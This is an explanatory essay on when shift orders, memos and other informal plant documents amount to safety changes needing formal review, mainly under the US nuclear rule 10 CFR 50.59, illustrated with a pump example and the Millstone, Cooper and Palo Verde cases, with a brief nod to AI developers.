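# When informal operating documents require formal safety review: high-hazard industries and AI developers

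## Informal operating documents and formal safety review

Nuclear reactors, chemical plants and offshore oil platforms operate under formal safety documents, which include hazard analyses, operating limits and approved procedures. Any change to these documents must go through a prescribed review. Managers and shift supervisors also run daily operations through orders, memos, emails and short assessments, most of which do not go through that review. An *informal operating document* is any such piece of writing that directs or justifies operation without passing through the formal process. This is usually not a problem, but it becomes one when the writer has made a safety judgement that should be made in the formal process.

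Suppose a plant has a standby cooling pump that starts automatically when the water level in a vessel drops. At ten in the evening, a routine test shows that the automatic start has failed, though the pump still runs well and an operator can start it from the control room. The replacement part will arrive on Thursday. Shutting down would cost money and carry some risk, and the engineers who know the safety analysis have gone home. So the shift supervisor writes half a page telling the next crew that the automatic start is out of service, that an operator will watch the water level and start the pump by hand if the level falls below two metres, and that operation may continue until the repair.

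Regulators and accident investigators have had to decide, often after something had gone wrong, whether a note was a routine instruction or a safety evaluation. The same question arises at companies that develop AI, where the note might be a chat message and the safeguard a monitor on a model.

### Orders, memos, emails and chat messages

The best-documented kind of informal document is the shift order. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil reactors, distinguishes two kinds in a procedure for its inspectors, *Part 52, Plant Procedures*. A standing order gives instructions "of a general and continuing nature", such as how one crew hands over to the next. A special order or night order applies for a short time and covers matters such as special operations, housekeeping and data taking.

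The US Department of Energy (DOE), whose contractors run nuclear weapons and research sites, calls these notes timely orders. The samples in DOE's *Guide to Good Practices for Timely Orders to Operators* (1993) cover routine matters. In one, a manager has an air compressor locked out for overhaul. In another, staff are to keep measuring the conductivity of the drinking water so that engineers can choose a better instrument.

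Other kinds of document have fewer rules. A manager writes an operational decision memo to set out an equipment problem, the options and the choice made. An email instruction typically goes from an engineer in an office to the people doing the work. A short risk assessment, often a one-page form, records why a team thinks it can carry on with impaired equipment. A chat message can serve any of these purposes in one line. The form matters little to inspectors. DOE's guide for its assessors, for example, counted contractor memos, temporary administrative procedures and even notes on loose-leaf paper as timely orders.

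Hazardous plants need this kind of writing. DOE recommended orders particularly for times when staff need direction and the responsible manager is away, as is the case most nights. Formally revising a procedure takes longer, though not always as long as people assume. DOE's order on the conduct of operations (2010) allowed one senior operator and one senior manager to approve a minor procedure change, with the standard review to follow within two weeks. The supervisor with the broken pump could not use this route because she had only her own signature.

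Both DOE and the NRC saw a risk that orders would be used in place of procedures. DOE wrote in 1993 that orders "should never be used to replace or change facility procedures". It wanted every order to carry a date and either a period of validity or a cancellation date, and it advised managers to review the order book monthly and move long-running orders into a procedure or policy. The 2010 DOE order called for designated reviewers and approvers, and for provisions to stop orders from substituting for procedure revisions. NRC inspectors who review a new reactor's paperwork check a tenth of the current orders and instructions to verify that nobody is using them in place of procedures.

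DOE's *Conduct of Operations* (2026), which replaced that order in August 2026, has only one sentence on the subject, which requires operators to have practices for timely written direction from management. It drops the explicit bar on substitution. Requirements that DOE has already written into contracts stay in force until someone modifies the contract, so little may change at first. But an inspector who objects to a misused order at a site with a new contract will have less text to cite.

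### The basic terms

The *safety basis* is the set of analyses, limits and commitments that underlie permission to operate or, for a developer without a licence, its own claim that the risk is acceptable. For the pump, it might include an accident analysis that assumes the pump starts automatically within thirty seconds of a low level.

A *degraded condition* is a loss of quality or functional capability in equipment or in another safeguard. The failed automatic start is one example. The term comes from reactor regulation, where NRC's *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Conditions Adverse to Quality or Safety* (2015) gave it its own entry. Becht's *Evaluation of Degraded and Nonconforming Conditions*, an engineering firm's guide, quotes the entry, which lists ageing, erosion, corrosion and improper operation as things that can reduce a system's capability, so the term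 covers more than breakdowns. The current edition, NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), has no such entry and refers simply to "conditions".

A *compensatory measure* is a temporary action that makes up for a degraded safeguard, such as having an operator watch the level in place of the automatic start. Plant staff sometimes call these measures "operator work arounds". Under NRC guidance, they should be documented, be fairly simple to carry out and place few demands on operators. When a person is substituting for an automatic device, the NRC wants the problem resolved quickly.

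The remaining terms describe the review process. *Screening* is a quick first check of whether a proposed change needs a full written evaluation. The next morning, an engineer finds that the safety basis mentions an automatic start and sends the note on for formal evaluation. A *formal evaluation* is a written assessment against fixed criteria that decides whether the change may go ahead without outside approval. The engineer would have to compare the operator's likely response time with the thirty seconds in the analysis and sign the result. *Prior approval* is permission that the plant must get from the regulator, or another designated authority, before it makes the change. If the operator is likely to be too slow, the plant must get this approval before it relies on a manual start.

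### Present safety, change and authority

The supervisor's half page combines three questions that regulators treat separately: whether the system is safe now, whether something that the safety basis relies on has changed, and who has the authority to accept the result.

The shift crew is responsible for present safety. At a US reactor, according to the 2019 NRC manual, a licensed senior operator on the crew decides whether equipment named in the plant's technical specifications (the operating limits in its licence) can perform its safety function. The standard is reasonable assurance rather than certainty, so equipment may still count as operable when its chance of failure has gone up, as long as confidence in it remains high. Equipment is either operable or inoperable, with no state in between. NRC's *Operability Guidance* explains that if equipment is inoperable and a limiting condition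 in the licence is therefore not met, the plant must shut down or follow the remedial actions that the licence permits.

Such a decision may leave very little written record. NRC inspectors may find the crew's judgement in a log entry, a work order or a ticked box. The crew may not have recorded its reasons, but the inspector can then ask for them. The manual gives the example of an emergency diesel generator whose bearing runs hot during a test. The senior operator decides that the generator is still presumed fit for service. An inspector then finds a temperature trend or a manufacturer's limit that the operator had not considered. Nobody has changed anything, and the two disagree only about whether the generator would work.

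At a reactor, the pump note might fail for this reason alone. If an automatic action protects one of the plant's safety limits, the NRC does not let the operator count equipment as operable just because someone is doing the job by hand.

*Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997) gives the fullest explanation of what counts as a change under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule that lets reactor owners make some changes without asking the NRC first. It presented the NRC staff's views to the agency's commissioners. The staff interpreted "change" broadly to include temporary and permanent modifications, additions such as a new procedural step, and subtractions such as abandoning a system in place. On this reading, the supervisor made a change when she put a person in place of the failed automatic start, but the failure itself was not a change. The staff wanted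 plants to evaluate such compensatory actions before using them, and the 2019 NRC manual likewise applies the rule to the temporary measure "itself (not the condition)".

Waiting can also amount to a change. Thompson reported the staff's position that a plant makes a de facto change to the facility when it passes up the first suitable opportunity to repair a defect. A note written on Monday night to apply "until the repair" is modest in scope. But if the part arrives on Thursday and nobody installs it, the same note is supporting a change its writer may never have considered.

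A threshold for formal review determines who has the authority to approve a change. Thompson called the reactor rule "a regulatory threshold", used to determine when the NRC must approve a change beforehand, "rather than a safety or acceptability test". The owner has to establish that a change is safe before the question of approval comes up, and approval may still be required: "A change can be safe, but still require review by NRC."

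A threshold for regulatory approval should catch some safe changes because the regulator based its permission on a particular analysis. If the plant departs from that analysis, the permission may no longer cover what the plant is doing, however sensible the new arrangement is. It is just as easy to make the mistake of treating a change as safe because it needs no approval. Correctly finding that no approval is needed settles only who may decide, and the owner must still show that the change is safe.

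One fair objection, which Thompson conceded, is that seeking approval could be burdensome for changes that met the definition then in force but had "little true safety significance". Deciding whether a change is safe also can't be fully separated from deciding whether it needs approval. Industry guidance from 1989, which he quotes, also has a step for each but describes them as "not independent", because the questions that decide whether approval is needed are themselves basic questions about safety. This overlap probably explains some of the trouble with informal notes. A supervisor who has thought hard about whether the plant is safe tonight has already considered much of what a formal evaluation would cover, and can easily feel that the review has nothing left to add.

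In an emergency, the NRC lets a reactor owner depart from the technical specifications without prior approval when it must act immediately to protect public health and safety. This exception does not cover keeping a plant running while waiting for a spare part.

### Why a document's title cannot settle the matter

In the pump note, the supervisor tells operators to start the standby pump by hand if the level falls below two metres. If the approved procedure already contains that step as a backup, the instruction is a reminder and can go in a night order. If the procedure relies on the automatic start and the crew now works differently, the supervisor has changed the procedure. If she knows that the safety analysis allows thirty seconds, estimates that an operator will need two minutes, and considers this tolerable until Thursday, she has accepted a risk. The same instruction can be any of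 the three, depending on the procedure and the safety analysis, so nobody can classify the note from its text or heading alone.

NRC staff reached much the same view about procedures. Thompson reported that staff treated items "not specifically identified as procedures" as procedures if they defined or described activities or controls over things such as plant functions, configurations and tasks. The industry's guidance was similar.

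The emphasis in a document also doesn't show whether it needs formal safety review. In one of DOE's sample orders, a manager forbids staff, in capital letters, to accept any shipment of transuranic waste (waste contaminated with elements heavier than uranium). The order is a big departure from routine, but the reason for it is a lawsuit, and the manager doesn't claim that operation stays safe with something missing. The pump note is far milder in tone but contains that claim, in the words "operation may continue".

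Screening should reveal such a claim, but it can easily fail. Thompson pointed out that if staff do not see something as a change, they will not begin a review of its effects. NRC inspections had found incomplete or hasty screening at a number of plants, which NRC staff attributed to misunderstanding of the rule's scope. A screener might look for a component by name in the safety report, fail to find it and stop there, although the component could affect equipment that the report did describe. The rule did not require plants to record screening decisions, though NRC staff thought that quality-assurance requirements might. If a night order never reaches a screener, the order itself may be the only record.

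An investigator who has only the order must look in it for a judgement that operation is still safe enough even though something the safety basis relies on has changed. *Safety-evaluation content* is a descriptive phrase for that judgement and has no legal standing. Each regime has its own legal terms. At US reactors, the dispute is over what counts as a "change", a "test" or an "experiment". Chemical plants have management of change, a required procedure for assessing and authorising changes to a hazardous process before they are made. UK offshore operators work to a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that an installation is safe enough for its stated use. The same note can meet one regime's definition but not another's, so finding the judgement in it does not by itself establish that its writer broke a rule.

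## The US nuclear rule on changes and degraded equipment

Under 10 CFR 50.59, the owner of a US reactor may change what the plant's final safety analysis report (the safety report) describes without asking the NRC, unless the change would alter the technical specifications or meet any of eight criteria. In those cases, the owner must first obtain a licence amendment. The safety report is the technical document on which the NRC based its decision to license the plant, and the owner must keep it up to date.

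In an invented example, a pipe leads out of a reactor building that would contain radioactive gas after a certain accident. A valve on the pipe is meant to close automatically on an accident signal, but it has sometimes stuck in recent tests, so the shift supervisor orders operators to close it by hand within ten minutes of a signal. According to the safety report, the valve closes automatically in about a minute. The accident analysis in the same report is more cautious and assumes that gas escapes through the pipe for fifteen minutes. Most shift orders are temporary, which complicates how the rule applies. The steps are clearest for a permanent change, so this example first assumes that the owner wants operators to close the valve by hand permanently.

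Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC in May 2025 to overhaul its regulations, but it had not altered the rule or the inspection manual chapters on operability and changes by 9 July 2026. The government's online edition of the rule, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, listed no amendment after December 2024 as of that date. The NRC's contents list for its inspection manual, dated 13 July 2026, still gives the 2019 chapter on operability and the 2021 chapter on changes.

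### "Change" and "procedures as described"

Under the rule, a change is a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the equipment will perform it. The shift order does not alter the valve, but it counts as a change because it puts a person in control of something that a circuit used to control. The NRC adopted this definition in 1999. Two years earlier, in the draft guidance *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, NRC staff had read the term more broadly, counting any replacement as a change unless its design requirements were identical to the original's.

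The rule applies to procedures "as described" in the safety report. Under NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), chapter 0335 of the inspection manual, these include the report's own descriptions of how equipment operates and of what operators do, in what order and how fast. A sentence in the safety report saying that the valve closes automatically is therefore a procedure under the rule. The supervisor changed that procedure when she told her crew to do something else, although nobody has touched the plant's procedure binders. A document with "procedure" in its title falls outside the rule if it contains nothing about how staff operate or control equipment, even if the safety report describes it.

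The "facility as described" is just as broad. It includes the equipment, the performance that the safety report requires of it, and the calculations showing that it will perform. An owner can therefore change its facility by revising a calculation, even if the equipment stays the same.

The rule defines tests and experiments separately. If the supervisor had the crew hold the valve half open during operation to find out why it sticks, and the safety report's analyses did not cover a half-open valve, the owner would have to evaluate the test before running it.

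### Screening

The rule does not mention screening, and an owner may skip it and evaluate every proposal against the eight criteria. Owners who do screen can follow NEI 96-07, an NRC-endorsed guideline from the industry's association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). The screener asks whether the proposal has any adverse effect on a function described in the safety report, on how the plant performs or controls that function, or on the evaluation behind it.

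The size of the effect does not matter at this stage. Any change that reduces the capability, performance, qualification or reliability of equipment is adverse, and so is any change that takes the plant outside the ranges in the safety report. A proposal goes forward to evaluation if it has any adverse effect, even alongside good ones, or if the screener cannot rule one out. In the valve example, the supervisor might reasonably argue that the loss of reliability is tiny because an operator would have ten minutes to turn a handwheel, but that argument belongs in the evaluation, where someone has to write it down and defend it.

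The rule also covers indirect effects. A safety report might not mention a pump's bearings, but it does describe what the pump must deliver, so NRC expects owners to check that the pump can still deliver it with new bearings. Closing the valve by hand could also have an indirect effect if, for example, the operator has to prop open a door that keeps steam away from electrical equipment.

A proposed change with no adverse effect, such as replacing a part with an equivalent one, needs no further review under the rule. Labeling something "not safety-related" is not enough to exempt a change to it from review if the safety report describes it.

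Mistakes at this step are hard to spot from outside. The owner must send the NRC a summary of its evaluations at least every two years, but the summary need not include anything the owner screened out. The plant generally keeps screening records in its quality-assurance files, and an inspector who knows to ask for them can read them.

### The eight criteria

The owner must obtain a licence amendment before making a change that would:

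1. make an accident that the safety report analyses more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
3. increase the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally;
4. increase the consequences of an analysed malfunction more than minimally;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
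7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding;
8. depart from the method of evaluation that the safety report uses.

The NRC added the word "minimal" to the rule in 1999. Before then, a change needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", and the NRC staff's 1997 draft guidance applied this when it was uncertain whether a change would cause even a negligible increase. The NRC relaxed the wording because its original reviews had been cautious enough that small variations would not have affected the decision to license.

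The owner judges most criteria by engineering argument, without a numerical threshold, but the test for consequences, meaning radiation dose, is numerical. An increase is minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the dose already calculated and the regulatory limit, and if the new total stays within the guideline in the NRC's standard plan for reviewing licence applications. The NRC's examples use the thyroid dose at the site boundary after a fuel-handling accident, for which the limit is 300 rem and the guideline is 75 rem. A plant whose dose rises from 50 to 70 rem may go ahead, because the increase of 20 rem is within the 25 rem allowed. If the dose rises from 25 to 65 rem, the plant needs approval, because the increase is 40 rem and only 27.5 rem is allowed.

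The criteria measure how far a plant has moved from what the NRC reviewed, so the plant that ends at 65 rem must ask the NRC for approval even though the plant that ends at 70 rem does not.

Two of the criteria have no allowance for small changes. An owner that alters a design limit for a barrier needs approval even if the new limit is stricter. The other criterion covers calculation methods, because a less conservative method can increase the calculated margin without making the plant safer. For example, if an engineer assumes a damping value of 2 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent in an earthquake analysis, the calculated stresses in the pipes fall, but the pipes are no stronger.

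A benefit under one criterion cannot offset a harm under another. If a modification makes an accident rarer but a safety pump less reliable, the owner needs approval whenever the loss of reliability is more than minimal, even if the plant's overall risk figures stay the same. For the same reason, an owner cannot base its evaluation on an unchanged probability of core damage, although it may use probabilistic techniques to inform a particular answer. One objection is that this sends some changes to the NRC that make a plant safer overall. The Commission replied in 1999 that the rule deals with the accidents a plant was designed for, while the risk figures also cover more severe ones, so using them would require a more fundamental rewrite of the rule. However, parts of a change that cannot function without one another are evaluated together, which leaves some room for argument about which parts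 belong together.

If the owner wants to switch permanently to closing the valve by hand, the accident doesn't become more frequent, because the valve is needed only after the accident happens. The consequences for the public don't increase either, because ten minutes is within the fifteen that the analysis assumes, and NRC doesn't count a change within such a bound as an increase. But "consequences" also includes the dose to staff on site, so the engineer has to consider the operator who walks to the valve.

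It is harder to judge whether the change increases the likelihood of a malfunction more than minimally. An increase is minimal if the design assumptions still hold, and more than minimal if the change breaks a specific commitment to redundancy, diversity or separation. If the safety report includes a commitment to two independent automatic closures on this pipe, the owner needs an amendment. Without that commitment, the engineer can argue that a trained operator with five minutes to act is dependable enough. The engineer should also ask what happens if the operator closes the wrong valve, since that might be a malfunction with a result that nobody has analysed.

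### The written evaluation

If the engineer concludes that no amendment is needed, the owner must keep a written evaluation giving the reasons. The owner must keep records of changes to the facility until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years.

Each answer may be yes, no or "not applicable", but NRC staff do not accept a checklist. Each answer needs an explanation full enough for another knowledgeable reviewer to reach the same conclusion. Restating the criterion in the negative ("this change does not increase the likelihood of a malfunction") does not count as an explanation. For a very simple change, a conclusion with references to the documents consulted can be adequate.

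So the evaluation can be short. For the valve, it might be a page with the safety report's passage on the fifteen-minute assumption, the times three crews took in a drill, the radiation level on the route, the nearby valves an operator could mistake for this one, and an answer to each criterion. The shift order gives only the conclusion that closing the valve by hand within ten minutes is enough, so a reader has to trust the supervisor's judgment.

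### Whether the valve still works tonight

While the engineer writes, the plant is running with a valve that sticks. The senior operator on shift decides separately whether it may keep running this way, by making an operability determination under chapter 0326 of the manual. Suppose the technical specifications require this valve to be operable but set no closing time. (If they did set one and the valve missed it, the operator would have to declare the valve inoperable immediately.) Closing the valve keeps gas from escaping and does not protect one of the plant's safety limits, so the NRC does not rule out using a person as a temporary substitute.

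It does expect the plant to compare the operator with the automatic device he replaces. According to NRC, the plant should ask how the operator will recognise the signal, how long he needs to reach the valve, what heat, noise or radiation he will meet there, whether the shift has enough people, and whether the emergency procedures assume the valve closes automatically. Written procedures and training should be in place before the substitution starts, and a half-page order might count as a written procedure but does not provide the training.

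In an operability determination, the operator must also assume that the accident happens and judge whether the equipment would do its job. The operator therefore can't argue that equipment is operable because the problem will last only three weeks. The probability of an accident affects only how urgent the decision and the repair are. Engineers may use calculation methods that differ from those in the safety report, and the rule on changes does not apply as long as they use the results for operability and not for the final fix.

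Plants have sometimes put this reasoning into a document called a justification for continued operation. In Generic Letter 91-18, Revision 1, the NRC (1997) used that name for the technical basis for a request to operate in a way that the licence would otherwise prohibit. It found the industry using the name in at least two other ways. Some owners meant the whole process of dealing with a defect, and others meant the paperwork they prepared after deciding that equipment was operable. The NRC tolerated these uses but made clear that preparing a justification in its own sense did not authorise continued operation.

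### Accept, restore or compensate

An owner with a sticking valve will probably repair it. The 1997 letter adopted three options from a draft of NEI 96-07 for dealing with a defect, and the rule on changes applies differently to each.

An owner that accepts the defect as it is, or modifies the plant in a way that the safety report does not describe, has made a change and must evaluate it. In one of the NRC's examples, the safety report states that emergency pumps deliver 700 gallons of water a minute to the steam generators, but in a test they deliver only 500. The owner repeats the safety analysis by the same method, finds that 500 is enough, leaves the pumps in place and corrects the report. It must complete the evaluation, but it does not need the NRC to approve a license amendment.

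An owner that restores the equipment to its described condition needs no evaluation under 10 CFR 50.59. The repair instead falls under Appendix B, the NRC's quality-assurance requirements, whose Criterion XVI requires owners to correct such conditions promptly. The NRC measures promptness from when the owner discovers the defect. It considers whether the owner made the repair at the first opportunity, allowing for the time to design it, obtain parts or reach a shutdown if the work requires one.

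If an owner adds a compensatory measure in the meantime that involves a procedure change or a temporary modification, the owner has to review the measure for side effects, but that review leaves out the defect itself. In NRC's example, a plant closes a valve to stop a leak. Before closing it, the owner has to check whether the closed valve could also deprive other equipment of flow or complicate what operators have to do in an accident.

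For the shift order, this means that the review should cover the propped-open door, the dose to the operator and the gap he leaves in the crew, but not the unreliable closure. In an order like this one, the measure and the defect are hard to separate, because nobody can assess the use of an operator without asking whether ten minutes is fast enough. That question is part of the operability determination anyway, so an engineer who covers it in both places does little extra work.

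Maintenance is another exception, with a time limit. When technicians take equipment out of service to work on it, or alter something temporarily to support the work, the owner can rely on a risk assessment under a separate maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65. If the owner expects the alteration to remain for more than 90 days with the reactor at power, it must also review the alteration under 10 CFR 50.59. The 90 days apply only to alterations that support maintenance. NRC applies 10 CFR 50.59 to compensatory measures from the start, as it does to permanent changes. An owner might argue that an order written while waiting for a spare part supports the coming repair. The chapter doesn't address that argument directly, though its separate paragraph on compensatory actions counts against it.

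### How the NRC moved the line

The three routes replaced a stricter and less consistent position. A flow-chart footnote in the original Generic Letter 91-18, of November 1991, classed delayed or partial correction of a defect as a change subject to review. The main text gave owners two instructions that were hard to reconcile. If degraded equipment was still operable, the licence authorised the plant to run without further justification from the owner. But if the owner meant to resolve the defect through a change that required approval, it had to obtain the licence amendment before operating with the defect.

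This mattered more after the NRC learned that Millstone Unit 1 had carried out refuelling outages in a way that fell outside its design basis. Inspections at other plants then found more discrepancies between equipment and safety reports. In draft guidance published for comment in May 1997, NRC staff tried to explain what the 1991 footnote meant. They treated a missed opportunity for repair as a de facto change, and in the 1997 letter the NRC described the next refuelling outage as the outer limit of that proposal. Owners would have to evaluate every compensatory measure against the condition in the safety report. If a defect needed approval, the plant could keep running while the NRC considered the application. But once the plant shut down for any reason, it could not restart until it had the amendment or had fixed the defect.

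Commenters objected to all three. They called the restart ban arbitrary because a plant already running in the same condition was apparently considered safe enough to continue. They thought slow repairs should be handled by enforcing the quality-assurance requirements. Their best objection concerned compensatory measures. A plant with a defect and a helpful workaround will usually still look worse than the intact plant described in the safety report, and the wording then in force required an amendment for any increase in probability. An owner would therefore have needed permission to station an operator beside the sticking valve, but not to run the plant with the valve unattended.

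In July 1997 NEI sent the NRC its own guidance containing the three routes, and on 8 October the NRC adopted them. Waiting to fix a defect no longer counted as a change. Compensatory measures had to be reviewed only for their own effects. An owner that needed approval for its final fix could keep operating the plant, or restart it, as long as the necessary equipment was operable and the defect did not conflict with the technical specifications.

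### What the settlement left to enforcement

The new position was an improvement for anyone writing a shift order. The old comparison with an intact plant discouraged the people best placed to reduce the risk quickly from acting. Under the new position, a supervisor can post an operator at the valve, and an engineer can check that measure for side effects without reassessing the defect itself.

The settlement deals less well with slow repairs. NRC staff had pointed out in the 1997 draft that an owner planning to put its plant into the defective condition might have needed approval in advance. An owner that discovers the same condition and is slow to repair it does not have to compare it with the eight criteria. There is therefore no evaluation for another engineer to check or for the owner to summarise in its two-yearly report to the NRC. Enforcement depends entirely on an inspector noticing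 that the repair is late and showing that the owner had no good cause.

The NRC kept some means of limiting delays in repairs. The 1997 guidance still uses the refuelling outage, but as the point after which an owner has to justify a longer schedule explicitly in its own tracking documents. An owner that misses the first available opportunity for repair without good cause violates Criterion XVI, and the NRC may restrict operation. This is arguably harsher than the 1991 approach, which treated delay as a change. Under that approach, an owner could have evaluated the delay, found that it met none of the criteria, and filed a signed document to support never fixing the valve.

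Traces of the older view remain in the 2021 chapter, where NRC observes that prolonged removal of equipment from service appears to have the same effect as a change that removes it from the plant. NRC also requires owners to review an unintended departure from the safety report if they do not correct it. Neither passage gives a number of days, so an inspector could cite them to argue that a temporary arrangement has become a change, but would still have much to prove.

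### The valve order with one fact changed

Now suppose the supervisor wrote her order in the ordinary way, with a new actuator due in three weeks. The table gives the answer for that case and six variations.

| Facts | Evaluation under 10 CFR 50.59? | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| Repair due in three weeks | Only if the order itself may have an adverse side effect | Operability determination, prompt repair |
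| Technicians have the actuator apart and will restore it within 90 days | No | Risk assessment under the maintenance rule |
| The same work will take more than 90 days at power | Yes, if a review finds an adverse effect | The maintenance assessment as well |
| The safety report does not describe the closure, and nothing it describes depends on it | No | The plant's own controls on procedures |
| The accident analysis assumes closure within a minute | No different for the order, but the valve is probably inoperable | The remedial actions in the technical specifications |
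| The owner decides to keep closing the valve by hand | Yes, against the automatic closure in the safety report | A licence amendment if any criterion is met |
| Nobody repairs the valve and nobody decides anything | No | Enforcement of prompt repair |

Whether an order needs an immediate review of its side effects depends less on how long it lasts than on whether repair work is under way. An order that lasts three weeks while the plant waits for a part needs the review on the first night, but an identically worded order that lasts two months while technicians work on the actuator does not.

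The first row would change if the supervisor also told operators to switch off the automatic closure so that the valve could not stick halfway. The order itself would then remove a control that the safety report describes. The owner could no longer attribute the loss to the defect, and the order would need an evaluation.

The assumption in the accident analysis makes the largest difference. If the analysis needs the pipe closed within a minute, an operator who takes ten cannot perform the valve's function. The senior operator then has little ground for calling the valve operable, however the shift order is worded. The owner also could not simply make the slower closure permanent. Suppose the calculated dose is 20 rem with closure in one minute and 60 rem with closure in ten, and the limit is 300 rem and the guideline 75 rem, as in NRC's fuel-handling example. The permitted increase is 28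 rem, a tenth of the difference between 20 and 300. The actual increase is 40 rem, so the owner needs an amendment even though 60 rem is below the guideline.

If the owner decides to leave the valve as it is, the evaluation must again cover its unreliable closure, and the engineer has to compare an operator with the automatic device that the NRC reviewed. But if the part merely fails to arrive and the order stays in the binder, nobody has to make that comparison, even if no repair is in prospect. An inspector who finds the order two years later must work out when the plant first had a fair chance to fix the valve, and he cannot tell from the order, because its wording has not changed since the first night.

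## Three nuclear cases of changes made without the required review

A shift order gives an inspector a document to find. At Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Waterford, Connecticut, the owner ran refuelling outages outside the reactor's safety analysis for more than 16 years, but the NRC's notice of violation cites no document in which anyone decided to do so. At Palo Verde in Arizona, the decision was recorded in a revised test procedure. When Dominion removed a protection system from Millstone's other two reactors, it had a design change and a completed screening.

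### Millstone Unit 1 and the early fuel transfers

To refuel a reactor, workers shut it down and move some or all of the fuel into a pool of water, where the fuel keeps giving off heat. The heat declines with time, so the load on the pool's cooling system depends on how long workers wait before moving the fuel. According to the NRC's *EA-96-151* (1999), the safety report for Millstone Unit 1 covered two cases. In the normal case, workers would move part of the core 150 hours after shutdown, and the pool's own heat exchangers could remove the heat. In the "abnormal" or "emergency" case, they would move the whole core after 250 hours, and the reactor's shutdown cooling system would have to help cool the pool.

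The owner, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, made the emergency case its routine practice. Between 1974 and 1991 it started moving the whole core before the 250 hours had passed in ten refuelling outages, and before 150 hours in seven of those. From 1980 operators also connected the shutdown cooling system to the pool without a procedure for running the two together. Nobody calculated at the time whether the design could handle the hotter fuel.

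The NRC accepted that this had caused no actual harm. The pool stayed below its design temperature, and the two cooling systems together could always remove the heat. But in most of these outages the heat exceeded the design capacity of the pool's own heat exchangers, so the pool depended on a connection that operators were using without written instructions.

George Galatis and a citizens' group, We the People, made the matter public with a petition. According to the NRC, they alleged that the owner had knowingly violated its licence for about 20 years (NRC, 1996) and had moved more fuel into the pool during outages than its licence amendments permitted (NRC, 1999).

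The NRC eventually cited the owner for moving fuel too early but declined to cite it for routinely moving the whole core. The words "abnormal" and "emergency" in the safety report could suggest that whole-core transfers would be rare, but the NRC could not read them as a specific commitment to limit their frequency. The owner had described the practice to NRC staff at a meeting in June 1988, and the NRC encouraged whole-core transfers to reduce risk during shutdowns. The waiting times before moving fuel were binding because the safety report used them in its analysis, and any assessment of the pool's cooling depended on them.

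The distinction is sensible even if the NRC was also protecting itself, since the owner could have moved the whole core as often as it liked and stayed within the analysis by waiting. In a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman, the NRC's chairman reported an internal finding that regional staff had known about the whole-core transfers (NRC, 1995), and it would have been awkward for the agency to punish a practice its own staff had watched.

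The owner's formal paperwork was also wrong. In June 1988 the owner applied to store more fuel in the pool and submitted an analysis of the two standard cases, which it called conservative. It did not mention that its real transfers usually started sooner than the analysis assumed. The NRC saw this analysis as an obvious opportunity to compare the assumptions with actual practice, but nobody involved had done so. When the owner reported the problem in 1993, it described a hypothetical transfer at 150 hours and left out the dates of at least seven real transfers that had started earlier.

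The NRC found "careless disregard" of its requirements, which it treats as wilful. It classed the four violations together at Severity Level III on a four-level scale, where Level I is the most serious. It proposed no fine. Most of the violations were too old to penalise, Unit 1 had closed permanently, and the owner had replaced nearly all of its management. The NRC had already fined the company $2.1 million in December 1997 for wider failures at Millstone's three reactors.

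### The reforms that followed

In October and November 1995 the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, sent memoranda questioning the framework that had let this happen. According to *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997), NRC staff responded by reviewing the whole process for changes made without approval, and Jackson also asked for a separate study of what might have "produced earlier NRC recognition" of the problem. Millstone was not unusual. When NRC staff checked refuelling practices across the industry, they found nine sites, with fifteen reactors, that had to change either their practices or the licensing documents behind them.

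By May 1997 the NRC's concerns extended beyond refuelling. The US General Accounting Office, in a report reprinted in EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, found that the NRC was no longer confident that all plants were operating as designed. The NRC was requiring the owners of all 110 plants to certify that they were keeping to their approved designs. Its staff's review of the change process contributed to the 1997 guidance on degraded equipment and the rewritten rule of 1999.

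The NRC had already changed how it punished these violations. Its *Policy and Procedure for Enforcement Actions; Departures From FSAR* (1996) made it a Level III violation to skip the evaluation of a change if an owner would have needed an extensive one to be reasonably confident that the change did not need approval. Doing the evaluation afterwards and finding no problem would not reduce the level.

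The policy treated an isolated failure to document an evaluation less severely, as a Level IV violation, if there was evidence that the owner had adequately evaluated the change before making it. An email or shift order might provide that evidence if it contained analysis, but probably not if it gave only a conclusion.

The NRC also applied the rule to things owners had failed to do. At the Cooper plant in Nebraska, the safety report described an ice deflector that workers installed at the water intake each winter. In December 1996 they had installed only part of it. NRC's *EA-97-017* (1997) treated this as a change to the facility that the owner had not evaluated. Four months later the NRC adopted the guidance under which a slow repair no longer counts as a change, so an inspector might now cite an omission like this under the quality-assurance rules instead.

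### Palo Verde and the empty pipes

NRC's *EA-05-051* (2005) concerns a violation at Palo Verde, a three-reactor plant that Arizona Public Service Company runs near Phoenix. The violation occurred in June 1992, when the company revised a routine leak-test procedure to tell technicians to drain a section of emergency cooling pipe after the test and leave it empty.

If a reactor loses its cooling water through a broken pipe, emergency pumps first draw on a large tank. When about a tenth of the tank's water is left, the pumps switch automatically to the sump, a pit at the bottom of the reactor building where the spilled water collects. The drained pipe was on the line between the sump and the pumps. In a special inspection report, NRC (2005) put the trapped air at about 115 cubic feet, roughly 30 per cent of that line's volume. If the air reached the pumps, they could lose suction and stop delivering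 water, and a pressure surge known as water hammer could follow.

According to the safety report, the emergency cooling pipes "will be maintained filled with water". The report also gave figures for the pressure available at the pump inlets, which the company's engineers had calculated assuming the pipes were full.

The company drained the pipe for housekeeping reasons. Water left over from the leak test used to run into the sump at the next quarterly valve test, and someone had to clean it out. The revision sent the water to a floor drain instead. The company made the revision through a formal document, Instruction Change Request 61008, but the people who processed it decided that draining the pipe did not change the plant as the safety report described it, so they wrote no safety evaluation. The NRC found in the plant's records that a shift manager had questioned the change because empty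 suction pipes might stop the emergency cooling from working.

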